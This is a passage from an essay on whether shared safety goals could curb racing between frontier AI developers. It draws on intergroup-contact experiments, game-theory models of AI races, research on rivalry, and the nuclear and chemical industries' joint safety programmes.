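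The experiment that best fits their account is by Deschamps and Brown (1983), with 55 arts and science students. Pairs of groups worked towards a joint goal that would earn them a substantial sum of money. The two groups had comparable roles in some cases and distinct roles in others. The researchers told half the students that they had been divided by faculty, while for the other half the groups looked arbitrary. Before and after the task, the researchers measured how much the groups liked each other and how sharply they distinguished themselves from each other.

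Giving the groups comparable roles backfired. When the students knew that arts was working with science, comparable roles led the two sides to draw sharper distinctions between themselves. When the groups looked arbitrary, they made people like the other group less. Deschamps and Brown had predicted such trouble from social identity theory, which holds that people want their own group to stand out favourably from others. Two groups doing the same job are easy to compare, so each looks for ways to come out ahead.

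The experiment had only about 14 students for each combination of role and label, and the harm appeared on a different measure in each half. The result is also evidence that comparable roles do harm, which is a weaker finding than evidence that distinct roles improve relations between groups that already dislike each other.

If the finding holds up, it is a problem for frontier developers, which are very similar companies. They hire from the same pool, build the same kind of product and publish scores on the same tests. A joint safety project that put two near-identical teams on one problem would invite the comparisons that hurt the arts and science students. Giving one company the biological risks and another the cyber risks would at least give each its own area to be good at.

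The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Gaertner's students gave up an identity that hardly mattered to them, while Deschamps and Brown's arts students kept one that did. Competing companies are closer to the second case, since they cannot become one group without merging. Their employees might still feel that they belong to a shared profession, such as AI safety research, as well as to their own company.

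### Team-mates and opponents

Laboratory groups last an hour or two, and their members have no history. Economists have since studied long-standing groups that dislike each other. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2024) reviews this work, including Lowe's own experiment in India, published in 2021. He randomly assigned men to single-caste or mixed-caste cricket teams, and also randomly assigned the teams' opponents. Some men therefore spent the season playing alongside other castes, while others met them mostly as opponents.

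Men whose teammates all came from other castes later picked roughly 50% more players from other castes for a future match. Playing against men from other castes seemed to do some harm, but Lowe could not measure that effect precisely. The contrast supports Sherif's claim that people need a common goal as well as contact. Lowe's experiment also used random assignment, which Sherif's camp study lacked.

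Lowe also varied how he paid the players. Some earned money for their own performance, which gave team-mates a reason to compete, and others earned it for their team's performance. Mixed teams improved relations about equally under both schemes, which is encouraging for companies that want to cooperate on safety while competing for customers. However, the money was incidental in a cricket league, and no player risked losing his livelihood to a team-mate.

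An experiment at a factory in West Bengal tested whether the effects of mixed teams depend on how closely members must work together. The economist Ghosh (2023), whose study Lowe describes, randomly assigned Hindu workers to all-Hindu production teams or to teams that included Muslims. Some teams did assembly-line work that required constant coordination, and others did work that required little. In the teams that needed constant coordination, mixing lowered output but improved Hindus' attitudes toward Muslims. Mixing had neither effect in the other teams.

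That finding favours goals that are truly joint, but the tasks that brought people together were also the ones on which mixing slowed them down. A company in a race may be unwilling to accept that delay. It could easily prefer a looser arrangement, such as exchanging documents, which would slow it down little but, on this evidence, would change few people's attitudes.

Sports team-mates cooperate to beat another team, so part of the good feeling between them may come from having a common opponent, which Sherif treated as a different remedy from superordinate goals. Gaertner's merged groups also had an opponent. Worchel's students had no opponent, only a standard to meet, and success still brought them together, so an opponent is not essential.

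### Christians and Muslims in the same football team

The most demanding of these experiments involved people who had recently fled a war. The Islamic State of Iraq and Syria (ISIS) displaced about 100,000 Christians to Iraqi Kurdistan when it overran the Mosul area in 2014, and many of them believe that their Muslim neighbours helped ISIS. For *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (2020), the political scientist Mousa invited 42 Christian amateur teams in two cities to join two-month football leagues. Each team received three extra players, who were Muslims also displaced by ISIS for a random half of the teams and Christians of similar skill for the other half.

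Mousa then watched what the Christian players did, which is a better guide than what they said. Those with Muslim team-mates behaved differently in and around the league:

- They were 13 percentage points more likely to say they would accept a mixed team the next season.
- They were 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship prize.
- They were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims six months later.

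The last figure partly reflects team-mates who stayed together, but 15% of the mixed teams also recruited Muslims from other teams or from the neighbourhood.

Mousa found almost no effects outside football. She gave every player an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city forty minutes away by car, and invited everyone to a mixed dinner with dancing. She also let players give their $1 survey payment either to a Christian organisation or to a neutral one that served both communities. Men from mixed teams did not differ detectably from the others on any of these measures. They were also no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbours and no less inclined to blame Muslim civilians for what Christians had suffered. They did agree more often that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary, though agreeing with that statement requires little of a person.

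The difference may be partly due to how much each act demands. Voting for a good sportsman takes almost no effort, whereas a trip to Mosul takes fuel, time and some nerve. Mousa makes this point herself, and it matters for AI developers because slowing down also requires a sacrifice. A shared project could make people at rival companies more generous in small ways without making them any more willing to give up a lead.

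Mousa found that mixed teams that reached the final improved the most, and she saw better behaviour towards Muslim strangers only on those teams. All-Christian teams that did well changed little. This fits Worchel's finding that success matters, though Mousa did not plan the comparison in advance, and getting along may have helped teams win. Matches between mixed and all-Christian teams did not produce more yellow and red cards than other matches, so competing did not visibly make things worse.

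### How far the effects spread

Reviews of many experiments find the same limit, though the older reviews were optimistic. In 2006 Pettigrew and Tropp combined 515 studies of contact between groups, not all of them experiments, and found that contact usually reduces prejudice, by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another, so this is a fairly large shift. They also found that the benefit spread to the rest of the other group and to groups that had taken no part.

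Elizabeth Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green (2019) reviewed only experiments that assigned people at random and measured the results after a delay. They found 27, with an average effect of 0.39, and noted that contact between groups reduced ethnic prejudice less than other kinds. But Lowe, summarising their review, points out that the least precise studies reported the largest effects, as one would expect if researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. The three experiments that had committed to an analysis plan beforehand had an average effect of 0.016, practically zero.

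Lowe followed up that suspicion by reviewing 34 preregistered experiments, covering 35,391 people in 20 countries. He counted only the outcomes that the researchers had named as primary. In the 22 experiments that separated the effect of contact from that of other help, such as job training, he estimates an average effect of about 0.04. That would move a yes-or-no answer from 50% to perhaps 53%, and the margin of error includes zero. The effects were not meaningfully larger in the 16 experiments that brought people together in person with equal status, common goals, cooperation and the backing of some authority.

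The average effect is small, but the estimate was larger when the outcome included the particular people participants had met (about 0.16) than when it concerned the other group in general (about 0.03). The larger estimate rests on only six experiments, and the true effect could be zero. Joint work seems to improve feelings towards team-mates more reliably than attitudes towards their group, which is consistent with Hewstone and Brown's warning that liking a team-mate teaches people little about the team-mate's group.

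The effects of even intense contact often fade. The Norwegian army randomly assigned recruits to rooms for eight weeks of boot camp, where they shared orders and goals. Men who lived with women held more egalitarian views at the end, but the difference had vanished six months later. Contact can also backfire. Lebanese and Syrian youths who spent twelve weeks in mixed classes became less prejudiced on some measures but five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture, mostly because fewer Lebanese, the dominant group, attended. Lowe's estimates imply that roughly a quarter of future contact projects would do some harm, even if they were well designed.

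This suggests that safety teams from two rival AI companies may well come to trust each other if they work together for a year. It gives little reason to expect that trust to spread to the colleagues who decide when a model ships, since they never met anyone from the other company.

The comparison needs care because most of the field experiments mixed individuals into one team, whereas Sherif's boys stayed in two groups, as rival companies would. Some laboratory studies kept groups intact, but they lasted only about an hour. Like Sherif's camp study, the experiments in Lowe's review measured hostility, not how hard people compete.

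### The seven conditions

None of these studies used competing firms. The participants were schoolboys, students, recruits, amateur sportsmen and workers at a single factory, and none of them could lose a market by cooperating. Evidence on that risk has to come from research on rivalry between firms. The psychology studies identify conditions that were present when joint work went well, but the evidence is much stronger for some conditions than for others.

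Sherif built four of the conditions into his theory, Worchel added success, and the remaining two come from the way the camp ran.

| Condition | Source | Tested, or only present in the camp? |
|---|---|---|
| Compelling: the goal matters more to each group than what it gives up | Sherif's definition of a superordinate goal | Only present. No later experiment varied how badly people wanted the goal, and most of the prizes were small. |
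| Joint: no group can reach the goal alone | Sherif's definition | Partly tested. Attitudes in the West Bengal factory improved only where the work needed constant coordination, and Lowe's cricketers warmed to team-mates but not to opponents. |
| Visible: each group can see whether the other does its part | The camp's set-up, which Sherif did not list as a condition | Only present. The later experiments also had people work within sight of each other, so nobody learned what happens when they can't. |
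| Repeated: the groups share a series of tasks | Sherif's second hypothesis | Only present. None of these experiments compared one task with several. |
| Successful: the joint effort works | Worchel | Tested in the laboratory, with a large effect on former competitors. Mousa's finalists give it weaker support. |
| Contest suspended: the groups no longer compete for the prize that divided them | The order of events at the camp | Only present. Worchel left a small prize undecided and Lowe paid team-mates to outdo each other, but neither kept the original contest going during the joint work. |
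| Members follow their leaders | Sherif's argument that a leader too far out of step loses followers | Only present, and thinly. None of these experiments varied what leaders did. |

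## How far a shared danger changes a developer's reasons to race

The boys at Robbers Cave gave up little by cooperating, only some effort at the water tank and 39 cents or less each for the film. A frontier developer that slows down while its rivals carry on could lose customers and investors. Companies would therefore find it much harder to meet the first of the seven conditions, that the goal matters more to each side than what it gives up. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to compare the goal's value to a developer with what the developer would give up.

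### Two developers and one disaster

Suppose two equal developers must each decide whether to be careful or to race. If both are careful, each earns its usual profit, which counts as 0. If one races and the other is careful, the racer gains 30 and the careful developer loses 40. If both race, neither gets ahead, and the commercial result for each is 0. Racing therefore leaves a developer 30 better off if its rival is careful and 40 better off if its rival races.

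Each racer also adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which each developer would lose an amount D. Each racer therefore adds an average loss of 0.05 × D for both developers, even if the other developer is careful. The table gives one developer's total for three sizes of disaster. The numbers are invented, so only the pattern matters.

| What the developers do | D = 200 | D = 700 | D = 1,000 |
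|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races, its rival is careful | 20 | −5 | −20 |
| It is careful, its rival races | −50 | −75 | −90 |
| Both race | −20 | −70 | −100 |

At D = 200, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the rival does, getting 20 instead of 0 if the rival holds back and −20 instead of −50 if the rival races. Both therefore race and end up at −20, though both would have had 0 if they had held back.

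At D = 700, a developer does better to be careful if its rival is careful (0 versus −5) but to race if its rival races (−70 versus −75). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. At D = 1,000, a developer does better to be careful even if its rival races.

Racing is worthwhile only if the gain from it exceeds 0.05 × D. A gain of 30 is no longer enough once D reaches 600, nor is a gain of 40 once D reaches 800. The danger the rival adds does not affect this comparison, because a developer faces it whether or not it races.

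D is the developer's own loss from the disaster, which may be far less than everyone else's. Shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so a disaster that kills a million people may be no worse for them than one that only bankrupts the company. Leaders and staff may care about much more than the company's value. An appeal to a shared danger is therefore partly an attempt to get decision-makers to count harm to outsiders as their own loss.

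### What trust can do

Joint work between rivals can build trust. To see when that trust would change a developer's decision, let q be the chance that its rival will be careful. Racing gains the developer 30 if the rival is careful and avoids a loss of 40 if not, for an average benefit of 40 − 10q. Racing is the better choice when that average exceeds 0.05 × D.

At D = 700, the danger from racing lowers a developer's payoff by 35, so care is the better choice once q, its confidence in its rival's restraint, exceeds 50%. If joint projects raised each developer's confidence in the other from 40% to 60%, both would switch from racing to care. The developer would need to be more than 75% sure of its rival's restraint at D = 650, and more than 25% sure at D = 750. At D = 200, no amount of trust is enough, because even a developer certain of its rival's restraint gains 30 by racing and loses 10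 from the danger.

That result holds if the developers choose once. Suppose instead that they choose repeatedly, and each stays careful until the other races, then races in every later round. At D = 200, a developer that breaks the truce gains 20 in that round and loses 20 in every later one, so neither benefits from breaking it as long as the chance of another round is at least one half. This requires that each developer can see when the other has cheated and that no single round settles the contest. The AI race may not meet these conditions. A developer that expects to reach AGI first, and to win nearly everything by doing so, has little reason to fear later punishment.

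A company or a government could also change things other than trust. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, lists five factors that favour cooperation between developers: high trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, a small loss from cooperating when the other developer does not, a small gain from exploiting a cooperative rival, and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates. In the example, the loss from unreturned cooperation is 40 and the gain from exploitation is 30. Cutting both to 8 would make care the better choice at D = 200, even with no trust.

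### Whether a bigger danger always brings more care

In the example, a large enough disaster always makes care the better choice, but this depends on the assumption that the second racer adds as much danger as the first.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, assume instead that one racer is enough to harm both sides. In their model, two countries each choose once whether to accelerate, at the same time and with the same information. One country is certain to build AGI first, and this is worth A to that country and B to the other. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. Both lose c if either accelerates.

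A country that accelerates against a careful rival then gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B), before counting the shared cost c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is one quarter, the gain is 20. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 20, and in a game like the stag hunt when it is above 20, where the outcome is stable if both are careful or both race. But however large c is, care is never the better reply to a rival that is already racing, because the rival has already brought the cost on both countries. Abraham and colleagues list the assumption that a second racer adds no risk among the model's limits, and say that the game would change if it did.

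*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) generalises the point. It argues that a catastrophe that strikes everyone, whoever causes it, counts equally against racing and holding back, so it does not restrain a race however terrible it is. On this argument, a developer can be sincerely frightened and race anyway. Its decision then depends largely on whether it believes its own restraint would lower the danger. Amodei believes that it would, because he rejects the idea that AI is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster and holds that developers' choices determine how large the risk is. A developer that thinks its own restraint would make no difference has no reason to hold back alone, though it would have strong reason to join an agreement that bound everyone.

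The RAND model in Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, supports the view that danger has to build up before it encourages cooperation. The players are again two countries. Cooperation would bring them the most economic growth, but the stable outcome is mutual sabotage. Adding repeated play, new weapons and the option of a first strike makes matters worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear only when Root adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse and loss of control.

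Both RAND models concern governments, which do not compete for customers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closest to modeling rival companies. Its two firms care only about profit and can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than a firm's top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

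Fudenberg and Koh find three regions much like the columns of the table. When risk is low, only racing is stable. When risk is high, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not. In between, either can be stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

The boundaries have simple formulas if the rate of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of a firm's top speed. Pacing becomes stable once the disaster rate reaches (1 − g)(α − β), and racing stops being stable above (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes the firms more willing to slow down because they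 give up less growth by keeping pace with it.

In the middle region, a firm still earns slightly less if it slows down alone. In one worked case, a leader whose rival races on earns 0.3396 for each unit of its current profit rate if it eases off, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing. That gap of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going.

In the low-risk region, both firms earn more when both race than when both pace, because better models enlarge the market. Neither firm wants an agreement to slow down, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. The two-developer example leaves out this possibility because it gives mutual racing a commercial value of 0. If AI companies are in the low-risk region, the people who need them to slow down are outside the companies.

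Fudenberg and Koh's model treats the speed of safety research as fixed, although real developers do much of this research themselves and so partly choose its speed. The model also leaves out any concern for the public, which Fudenberg and Koh note would make pacing easier to sustain.

### How many rivals, and what they know of each other

The oldest of these models, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), covers more than two competitors. Each team has some ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first AI. Its safety level is also its chance of success, so a winner at 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to all. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

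Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for the risk. The table applies them to a case in which the largest possible gap in ability between teams equals what a team gains by dropping every precaution.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, nobody knows any team's ability | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity 1, everybody knows every team's ability | 67% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5, nobody knows any team's ability | 0% | 60% |
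| Enmity 0.5, everybody knows every team's ability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every row. A more recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) points the same way. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), they find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources toward speed.

Surprisingly, the danger increases when teams know each other's positions. The leader then needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second team, so its safety level equals its lead divided by enmity (e). A leader with a large lead can be careful, but with enmity 1 and a lead of 0.1, it accepts a 90% chance of disaster. This is worrying for a field in which outside testers publish rankings and the top three models are very close.

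It makes the strong assumption, though, that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, lets luck affect the outcome. Rivals who learn each other's abilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Unless small leads nearly always decide the race, the first effect is stronger, and races are safer when everyone knows all the abilities than when each side knows only its own. The paper also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause harm. In its model, the race grows more dangerous as the loser's carelessness matters more. That seems closer to AI, where a company in third place can still release a dangerous model.

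Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful about openness because, in their model, a firm that knows a rival's capability can check whether the rival has kept to the agreed pace. When firms can hide new models for a while before releasing them, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. At intermediate risk, pacing then survives only if the delay is short enough. Armstrong's warning is about firms knowing how strong their rivals are, and an outside inspector could in principle report whether a firm is keeping to the agreed pace without revealing its strength.

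### Short races, long races and pledges

Unlike the models above, *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who imitate the more successful among them. Safe developers give up some payoff in every round and move at speed 1. Unsafe ones give up nothing and move faster, but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. A third type starts safe and then copies whatever its rival did last.

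In a short race with a huge final prize, if unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, safe behaviour spreads only when the chance of a setback is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers would all do better if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour takes over. Below 33%, they do better by being unsafe. Han and colleagues compare outcomes by the developers' average payoff, so unsafe behaviour could be bad for the public even below 33%.

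In a long race, the steady income from each round matters more than the distant prize, and safe developers do well over a much wider range. In RAND's repeated version of its first model, cooperation is also easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. On both accounts, a developer that believes AGI is a few years away will be harder to restrain than one that expects to sell models for decades. This is a problem for anyone who hopes urgency will bring the companies together, because urgency may also make them expect a shorter race.

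Pledges can help in this setting if breaking them is penalised. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) simulates developers who can promise each other to be safe before a race begins. Anyone may refuse, and nobody punishes a developer for unsafe work it never promised to avoid. If a developer promises and then cheats, either the rival it deceived or an outside body slows it down. In a short race this gave better results than punishing all unsafe work. Some simulated developers promise only to exploit those who are sincere, and the penalty restrains them. The simulation also assumes that the others notice the cheating.

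All of this assumes that players respond to the size of the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested people in a similar game and found that they hardly did. Domingos and Han set the maximum risk from playing Unsafe at 10%, 60% or 90%. People chose Unsafe about as often at 90% as at 60%, contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction. The rival's last move was the most reliable predictor of what a player did next. The danger was private, so it could not create a shared goal, and the findings on rivals' moves came from unplanned analysis. Still, the experiment suggests that warning developers about larger disasters may do less to reduce racing than showing them a rival that holds back.

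### How much of the rivalry is hostility

The "enmity" in Armstrong's model measures how much worse a team feels if a rival wins. It could equally reflect dislike, lost money, or a belief that the rival would handle powerful AI badly. Superordinate goals work by reducing dislike, so it matters how much of the enmity between AI companies is dislike.

Some of the rivalry between developers is plainly personal. Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research until the end of 2020, when he left with several colleagues to found Anthropic, which has competed with OpenAI ever since. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, India's prime minister had the executives on stage join raised hands, but Amodei and Sam Altman, who were standing side by side, did not take each other's. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He sued OpenAI in 2024,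 claiming that it had betrayed its nonprofit mission, and then led a $97.4 billion bid for control of the company. OpenAI countersued in 2025, accusing him of harassment. It is hard to tell how much of this is a grudge and how much is business strategy.

There is less sign of two hostile camps among the developers' staff. AI researchers often move between rivals, whereas no boy at Robbers Cave changed sides. In 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both moved to Anthropic. Amanda Askell, who wrote about the conditions for cooperation while at OpenAI, also moved there. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a joint letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes that several of the safety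 researchers who left OpenAI and other laboratories in 2024 said commercial schedules were taking precedence over safety, but each departure also left one fewer person inside to object.

Research on rivalry suggests that the leaders' feelings could matter anyway. *Whatever It Takes to Win* (Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes ordinary competitors, who want the same thing and are interchangeable, from rivals, whose history makes beating a particular opponent matter more than the prize alone would justify. Rivalry grows when competitors are similar, meet repeatedly and are evenly matched. OpenAI and Anthropic meet all three conditions, since they sell the same kind of product, release models within weeks of each other and trade places in the rankings.

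Using records of past contests and several experiments, Kilduff and colleagues linked rivalry to unsportsmanlike conduct, deception and a willingness to use unethical tactics in negotiation. *Going for It on Fourth Down* (To, Kilduff and colleagues, 2018) reports that American football teams made riskier choices against rivals than against other opponents, and that people in a laboratory took more risks when they competed face to face with a rival. Safety processes exist to prevent this kind of risk-taking and rule-bending.

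Evidence about rivalry in sport may not carry over to companies with boards and legal departments. The clearest business case that Kilduff and colleagues describe is British Airways, whose executives admitted in 1993 to a "dirty tricks" campaign against Virgin Atlantic that included telling Virgin's customers that their flights were cancelled. Kilduff and colleagues present this only as an anecdote. They also cite evidence that companies that meet in many markets sometimes compete less aggressively, because each fears that an attack in one market will bring retaliation in another. AI companies meet in coding tools, chatbots and business software, so the same fear could restrain them even if they felt no friendlier toward each other.

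Bidders at auctions are more likely to go over their own limits when they face a few competitors than when they face many, possibly because a few are easier to see as rivals. This finding fits badly with Armstrong's model, in which cutting the number of frontier developers lowers the risk, because having fewer developers could make the remaining contest more personal.

In the payoff example, making peace between rivals would change the outcome only if the commercial gain from racing were already close to the loss from the danger. Suppose that beating a hated rival is worth an extra 6. At D = 700, the gain from racing against a careful rival rises from 30 to 36, which exceeds the 35 lost to the danger, so a stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Reconciling the two chief executives would make it a stag hunt again. At D = 200, suppose that 6 of the original 30 came from hostility. Removing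 it leaves a gain of 24 against a loss of 10, and both developers still race.

The evidence that money matters is much stronger than the evidence that feelings do. OpenAI's stalled revenue and unfilled funding round are measurable losses from falling behind, like the 40 in the example. The shortened testing of o3 also fits the commercial explanation better, because the rivals OpenAI reportedly wanted to keep up with did not include Anthropic, which had more personal history with OpenAI than any rival except Musk's company.

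If hostility had been the main cause of the race, the companies might have eased off somewhat after the exchange of praise in September 2026, but the November releases went ahead. This is only weak evidence that hostility was not the main cause, because companies plan and train a flagship model long before they release it, and two months of politeness may not have changed how anyone felt.

A developer that thinks itself more responsible than its rivals will also want to win for the public's sake. Amodei describes Anthropic's founding idea in similar terms, saying that the company would reduce the total risk from AI compared with a world in which it did not exist. Better relations between developers would weaken this motive only if they also persuaded each company that it could trust a rival that won.

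### Competing to be the safest

The same idea leads Amodei to the opposite of Sherif's remedy. Sherif ended the contest between his groups and then gave them a common task. Amodei's "race to the top" keeps the contest and relies on recruits and customers to reward careful companies, so rivals don't need to trust each other or share a goal. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, but also says that commercial pressure in the other direction "is very real".

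In the example, this amounts to a reward of r for being the only careful developer and an equal penalty for being the only reckless one. Racing against a careful rival then gains 30 − r, and racing against another racer saves 40 − r. At D = 200, the danger lowers a racer's payoff by a further 10, so an r of 20 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and any r above 30 makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. The argument is therefore sound in principle, and it can work where no amount of trust would. But the reward has to be large, at least two-thirds of what a developer could gain by racing.

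The history of safety policies gives the argument some support. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published its own version that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The companies may have imitated one another, but the British government had also pressed the leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Publishing a policy also takes little effort. A better test would be whether demanding practices spread as quickly as easy ones, and whether they last when a rival gets ahead. OpenAI's shortened testing of o3, sixteen months after it adopted its policy, is a bad sign on both points.

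Recruits and customers can reward only what they can see, such as a published policy or a model that refuses to help build a weapon. Most of a company's safety work is hard for them to see, so competition over safety should improve the visible parts of a company's conduct more than the hidden parts, and it may tempt companies to look safer than they are. Kilduff found that long-distance runners ran faster when a rival was in the race, so rivalry might make companies work harder at safety if they were competing to be the safest. But Kilduff also found that rivalry made people more willing to deceive.

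The hardest problem is that a company trying to lead a race to the top must stay near the front, which means building more capable models as fast as its rivals do. Amodei writes that the strategy works better for the company in front, because a leader can pull others along with more force. In Armstrong's model, a team with a wide lead can take more precautions, which is some reason to want a careful leader. But no developer has a wide lead now, and in Domingos and Han's experiment the players who fell behind were the ones who tended to choose Unsafe. A careful company that pulls ahead could therefore make its rivals more reckless even as it becomes safer itself.

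Slowing down is also the practice the market is least likely to reward. A customer may pay more for a model that is harder to misuse, but has little reason to pay for one that arrives six months late. Amodei seems to accept this. He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, which suggests that the market did not make up for the loss. In his November essay, he asks Congress for speed limits.

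## Nuclear and chemical companies that pooled their safety work

In nuclear power and chemicals, as in AI, customers seldom reward the precautions that prevent rare disasters. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Each accident damaged the reputation of its whole industry, and American companies in each industry later set up a joint safety programme. The nuclear programme seems to have worked much better than the chemical one.

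### How the nuclear institute works

The companies that ran America's nuclear reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. It is a private non-profit funded mainly by members' dues. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, Ellis (2015), a former head of INPO, attributes its success partly to a shared crisis and to one strong leader, William Lee of Duke Power. Ellis adds that companies were given an ultimatum to join. Every company licensed to run a commercial reactor has belonged ever since, and INPO now has 22 members.

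The title of Rees's 1994 study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the utilities' position well. A second meltdown anywhere in the country could have turned the public against all of them, however carefully the others ran their plants. The Price-Anderson Act also ties them together by making every reactor owner help pay for a very costly accident at any one plant. Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, points out that the owners in effect insure one another.

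INPO's inspectors visit each plant about every two years, according to INPO's chapter in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published in May 2026. A full review brings 18 to 25 people, who watch the staff at work and control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. Some of the reviewers work for other utilities. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, and employees on loan for 18 to 24 months make up about a third of its technical staff. These people take home what they learn about how other companies run their plants.

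INPO scores each plant from 1 (excellent) to 5. Its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) defines a 5 as a level where the margin to nuclear safety is "substantially reduced", and says that no plant had received one for over a decade. The scores grew out of a 1983 meeting of chief executives, for which INPO prepared indicators on every plant. The review team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in person, and often adds impressions too subjective for the written report.

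Members may not show the reports to outsiders or use what they learn from INPO for commercial advantage. INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly only because they trust it to keep their comments private. But the public cannot check the scores.

When a utility fails to fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive takes it up with the utility's chief executive, and then with its board if necessary. Some utilities have had to appear before INPO's board, which consists mostly of other utilities' chief executives. INPO's last resort is to suspend the utility's membership. As of 2007 it had never done so, but it had warned that a suspended utility would have trouble getting insurance. The industry's collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, reads INPO's reports, and INPO's evaluations affect members' rates. One participant in the expert study suggested a similar mutual insurer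 for AI developers.

INPO is backed by the NRC, which can shut down a reactor. INPO keeps its dealings with each plant private, but if it learns that a utility has broken a federal rule and not reported it, it must make sure the NRC finds out. King and Lenox note in their 2000 study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

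### How much safer the plants became

INPO's figures show a large improvement. In the early 1980s the typical plant produced 63% of its potential output, and its reactor shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91%, most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year, and radiation doses and industrial accident rates had both fallen to a seventh of their earlier levels. Median output is now above 93%. The NRC's assessments for 2025 put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in the top category, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). These assessments are not fully independent of INPO, however, because they draw on operating data that INPO collects.

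INPO does not account for all of the improvement. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell describe how the NRC inspected plants more often after Three Mile Island and demanded more detailed reports of abnormal events. In the late 1980s, several plants that the NRC judged unsafe shut down for years because of this closer monitoring. Owners also had a commercial reason to make much of the improvement, since a reactor earns money only while it runs. Every utility joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members.

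INPO's visits did not prevent a serious lapse at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where corrosion ate into the lid of the reactor vessel, undiscovered until 2002. INPO traced the problem partly to the plant's safety culture. It then told every plant in the country to discuss the case with its managers and supervisors, and its inspection teams checked what each plant had done in response. In the 1990s, the chemical industry had no comparable response when one of its companies had a near miss.

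### Responsible Care

In 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% in 1980. The industry's own polls showed that the public did not tell one company from another, except for people who lived within a few miles of a plant, so no company could improve public opinion by itself. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members produced most of the industry's output, launched a programme called Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership.

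Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 recommended practices on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. The codes listed what companies should do but let them set their own targets. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the demand for less waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress every year and sent the result to the association with its chief executive's signature, but the association did not require an outside check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

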